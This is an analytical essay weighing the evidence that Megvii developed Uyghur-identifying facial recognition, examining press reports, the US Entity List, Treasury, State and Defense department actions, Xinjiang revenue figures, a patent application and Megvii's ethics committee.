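*Chinese government starts using racist AI systems* (Flood, 2019) says the Times based its report on documents and interviews. The report's main finding, as summarized by the news agency AFP in the Jakarta Post's *China using AI to identify Uighurs across China* (2019), was that police used facial recognition that looked only for Uyghurs and kept records of their movements, including in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou. One city in central China ran the check 500,000 times in a month, presumably mostly on the faces of people who were not Uyghurs. Authorities in Shaanxi province wanted a camera system that "should support facial recognition to identify Uighur/non-Uighur attributes".

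This is better evidence about the police than about Megvii, because neither the 500,000 checks nor the Shaanxi request identifies Megvii as a supplier. According to The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019), the Times article mentioned Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision as companies that had worked on the technology. IPVM later wrote that the Times had identified Megvii as one of the firms "offering" Uyghur recognition, which is a slightly stronger claim, since a company can develop a function without selling it.

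IPVM found 12 government projects in China that required software to pick out Uyghurs, so the Shaanxi request was not unique. But a procurement specification only shows what an agency wanted to buy. Linking it to Megvii would require the winning bid or the contract.

The Huawei test report later supported the Times on one point, that Megvii had software of this kind. The Times published its story long before the document surfaced, so the two look like independent evidence. Neither shows that the cameras the Times described used Megvii's software.

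### The Entity List decision

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Twenty were Xinjiang police bodies: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and Hikvision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's published rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), accuses the police bodies of "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies of "enabling" them. It finds that all 28 "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in the campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

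The bureau did not explain what Megvii had done. The regulations require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", so officials should have had some facts, but they published none about any of the companies. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies to the list by majority vote and can remove them only by unanimous vote. The rule was exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment, so Megvii had no formal opportunity to respond before the rule took effect on 9 October.

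The only details specific to Megvii are its name and two addresses, both in Beijing. For Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin, the bureau also listed addresses in Xinjiang. This difference is weak evidence of how involved each company was in Xinjiang, because the addresses help exporters recognise a listed customer, and a company can sell to Xinjiang police from an office in Beijing.

The legal threshold for listing a company is also lower than the headlines suggested. The committee may list a company that has been involved in the activities in question or that poses "a significant risk" of becoming involved. It could therefore have listed a large supplier of police surveillance systems without proof that the company had built anything to target Uyghurs. The US government may have had such proof from intelligence or other unpublished sources, which outsiders cannot assess.

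Exporters need a licence to send Megvii any item covered by US export rules, and for most items the bureau's default is to refuse one. The rule does not stop Megvii from selling its own products, in Xinjiang or elsewhere.

Megvii replied that there were "no grounds" for the decision. AVCJ's *VC-backed Chinese AI companies hit by US blacklisting* reports that the company pointed out that Human Rights Watch had withdrawn its claim about Face++. SouthGATV's *Chinese AI unicorn Megvii files for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Megvii had already told potential investors in August that the allegations "were proven to be wrong". Human Rights Watch had indeed withdrawn the claim, but the bureau had cited neither the group nor the police app. The bureau gave no evidence, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the withdrawn claim influenced the decision.

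Megvii also called the listing "unsubstantiated", and Yin Qi told staff in an internal letter that the company would "fight" it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China AI start-up Megvii pushes ahead with IPO despite US blacklisting*. "Unsubstantiated" is a fair description of the published rule, but the finding may still have been true. There was also reason to wonder about the timing, because the announcement came days before high-level US-China trade talks, though the Commerce Department said the two were unrelated.

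### What Megvii earned in Xinjiang

*3 of China’s Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.’s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019) quotes Megvii's emailed protest, in which a representative said that projects in Xinjiang brought in around 1 percent of total revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. Pandaily's *Megvii Files For Hong Kong IPO to Drive R&D in AI Technology* gives Megvii's 2018 revenue as 1.429 billion yuan, so 1 percent would be about 14 million yuan, or $2 million.

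Megvii evidently offered the figure to show how little the region mattered to its business, and the figure supports that. Xinjiang has almost 2 percent of China's population, so Megvii earned roughly half as much per resident there as in the country as a whole. Other companies were doing very well in the region at the time. The Newlines Institute's *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China* estimates that Chinese technology firms have received billions of dollars in state money to build the "re-education" system since 2014.

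By giving this figure, Megvii also admitted that it had paying customers in Xinjiang in 2018, when the authorities were detaining Uyghurs on a large scale. Its statement did not identify the customers. They were most likely government agencies and their contractors, because city systems brought in about three quarters of Megvii's revenue that year, but a bank or an airport that used its software to check IDs is also possible. Sales to the police in Xinjiang are therefore likely but not proven. The admission also doesn't show whether the products included ethnicity recognition.

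Megvii's systems could still have been in use in Xinjiang in early 2019, even though the company reported no revenue from there for that period. A system that a customer paid for in 2018 would normally still have been running a year later. Megvii also sells to private contractors, according to Pandaily. If a contractor based in another province bought Megvii's software and installed it in Xinjiang, Megvii might have recorded the sale under the other province. The statement also doesn't cover 2017, when the mass detentions began, or anything after June 2019.

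Elegant gives no reason for the fall to zero. Megvii may have decided to leave Xinjiang, or its projects there may have ended. At about this time, SenseTime was pulling out of a "smart policing" company in Xinjiang. The China Project, citing the Financial Times, describes this as the first such withdrawal by a major Chinese technology company. Elegant reports no similar announcement by Megvii.

Some confusion between Megvii and SenseTime remains in the literature. The Newlines Institute originally wrote that Megvii had openly admitted its software was used in Xinjiang, then corrected the name to SenseTime. Megvii's admission in its emailed statement is narrower, covering projects and revenue but not what customers did with the products.

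### The patent applications

On 12 January 2021 IPVM published a report on patent applications by Chinese technology companies that mentioned classifying people by ethnicity. Megvii filed one of them in June 2019. *Huawei and other Chinese tech firms filed patents for AI tech*, an account of IPVM's findings by the consumer privacy site ProPrivacy, describes it as an application for a "portrait retrieval method and device". The invention corrects wrong labels in a database of face images. One of the labels was ethnicity, and the application, as quoted by the BBC, gave its possible values as "Han, Uighur, non-Han, non-Uighur and unknown". Megvii also wrote that the system could connect directly to facial recognition the police had already built.

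Megvii told IPVM that the labels came from third parties and that its technology only corrected mistakes in them. It denied any intention "to develop ethnic identification solutions". This explanation is better than its critics allowed. If a database held six photos of the same man, five labelled Han and one labelled Uyghur, software that recognised the six faces as one person could correct the odd label without judging what a Uyghur looks like. The patent application may describe something like this, and the BBC also understood the invention as a way to relabel pictures.

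Police who connected a system that re-labels images by ethnicity to their own would still have a more accurate database of who is Uyghur, whichever company had first applied the labels. Megvii's explanation also conflicts with its earlier denial. In December 2020, it told IPVM that its products were not designed to "label ethnic groups". A month later, it described its invention as a "functionality, which re-labels images using such attributes as age, gender and ethnicity".

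A patent application is still weaker evidence than the Huawei test. Applicants often list more uses and examples than they intend to build, because a broad description can help them claim more. Megvii's application shows that someone preparing its patents considered Uyghur ethnicity a natural example of a face label and the police a natural user, but not that the software existed.

*Chinese tech giants patent tools to identify, track Uighurs on streets* (2021), a Reuters story published by Daily Sabah, cites Charles Rollet, who worked on the report for IPVM. He argued that any Chinese facial recognition company with police customers will have software that detects Uyghurs. Megvii had police customers, but Rollet's argument, like Maya Wang's similar point about police requirements, is an inference from the market as a whole, not a separate finding against Megvii.

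Megvii promised to withdraw the application, which it called "open to misunderstanding", and said it would never develop or sell ethnic labelling. It is unclear whether Megvii did withdraw it. The scope of the promise is also uncertain, because a BBC caption refers to withdrawing "the original version", which suggests a revised one might follow. Even a full withdrawal would have changed little, because a company that abandons a patent application gives up its claim to exclusive rights but can still use the technology.

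Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* reports that IPVM had found explicit references to detecting Uyghurs in more than one Megvii patent document. Megvii agreed to withdraw only one, and said the other predated its AI code of ethics, introduced in mid-2019. The timing explains why nobody stopped the filing, but not why Megvii would leave it in place.

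### The Treasury, State and Defense departments

In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from buying or selling certain publicly traded securities of eight Chinese companies, including Megvii. Unlike the Commerce Department, the Treasury gave reasons for each company. Its *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* accuses Beijing Kuangshi Technology, which Megvii owns or controls, of creating "customized software designed to conduct surveillance activities of ethnic minorities, including Uyghurs". It says one such program could recognise Uyghurs and "send automated alarms to government authorities".

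The Treasury cited no sources, but the second accusation closely resembles press coverage of the Huawei test. *China’s Huawei backtracks after filing for patent to identify Uyghur faces*, a CNN story carried by KION eleven months earlier, had described software "capable of sending automatic “Uyghur alarms” to government authorities". Similarly, the Treasury's entry on Yitu mentions technology that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs" and is integrated into China's "rapidly expanding networks of surveillance cameras", much as AFP had summarised the Times report in 2019. Officials may have had other evidence, but judging by the published text alone, the alarm accusation probably comes from the document IPVM found and adds nothing to it.

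The Treasury's word "customized" is a stronger claim than that document supports, since the document lists the alarm as a basic function. If the Treasury knew of software that Megvii had made to order for tracking Uyghurs, that would be important new evidence and would directly contradict Megvii's statement that its products are not "designed or customized" for this purpose. The Treasury named no customer, contract or date.

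The Treasury's entries on other companies are more specific. It accused the drone maker DJI of supplying the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, and it accused Leon Technology of helping to build the IJOP. It made neither accusation against Megvii. It noted that Megvii had exported facial recognition software to Thailand and Pakistan, but those exports have no obvious bearing on Uyghurs.

The ban also did not legally depend on the Uyghur accusations. The executive order behind it covers companies that operate, or have operated, in China's surveillance technology sector, and Megvii's own accounts show that it is one of them. The immediate effect was small because Megvii had no publicly traded shares. It had let its Hong Kong listing application lapse in February 2020 and started another in Shanghai in January 2021, the South China Morning Post reported. The ban would have stopped American investors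 from buying the Shanghai shares if they had ever gone on sale.

The State Department was more open about its sources. It wrote that Huawei, Megvii and Hikvision had developed "Uyghur alarm" technology. Its human rights report attributed the alarm to "media reports" from December 2020, according to a note that Rollet added to IPVM's article in October 2021. The claim about Megvii repeats what IPVM and The Washington Post had published, but the claim about Huawei blurs the difference between testing another company's software and developing one's own.

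The Defense Department added Megvii to its separate list of what it considers Chinese military companies in January 2024 and removed it a year later. That list concerns links to China's armed forces and defence industry, so neither decision is evidence about the surveillance of Uyghurs. The removal did not lift the Commerce or Treasury restrictions, which rest on different legal authorities.

Several US departments have acted against Megvii or criticised it, but their statements should not count as independent evidence. The State Department repeated press reports, the Treasury seems at least partly to have done the same, and the Commerce Department did not disclose its evidence. Anyone who treats these statements as further confirmation of the Huawei test report may be counting the same document two or three times.

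### Ethics principles and the ethics committee

Megvii has mainly answered concerns about misuse by pointing to its ethical safeguards. It published its AI principles (Megvii, 2019) on 8 July 2019, about a month after the Human Rights Watch correction and seven weeks before it applied to list in Hong Kong. It promised to follow "generally-accepted ethical principles" and declared that "we do not weaponize our technologies".

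The listing prospectus gave more detail, according to Dai in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. Megvii told investors that it had set up a committee to oversee AI ethics and brief the board, and that employees could report concerns to it in confidence. "These are real policies, not mere words", Yin wrote, but acknowledged that these were "early days".

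Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the Schneider Electric executive whom the prospectus named as a member, cast doubt on this when he told IPVM that he had declined to join "before that committee was ever assembled". If he is right about the timing, Megvii may have described the committee to investors before it had ever met. But as an outsider, he might not know exactly when the others started work, and Megvii may have approved the committee on paper before filling its seats. Still, it is odd that Megvii got the membership wrong, because it had asked investors to treat the committee as evidence of good conduct.

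The timing could still help Megvii in one respect, because the Huawei test in January 2018 and the patent application in June 2019 both came before it published its ethics principles. The evidence would look much the same if Megvii had built a Uyghur alarm, reconsidered and then adopted rules against such products. But Megvii has never given that explanation, and it contradicted it in January 2021 by maintaining that it had not developed ethnic labelling.
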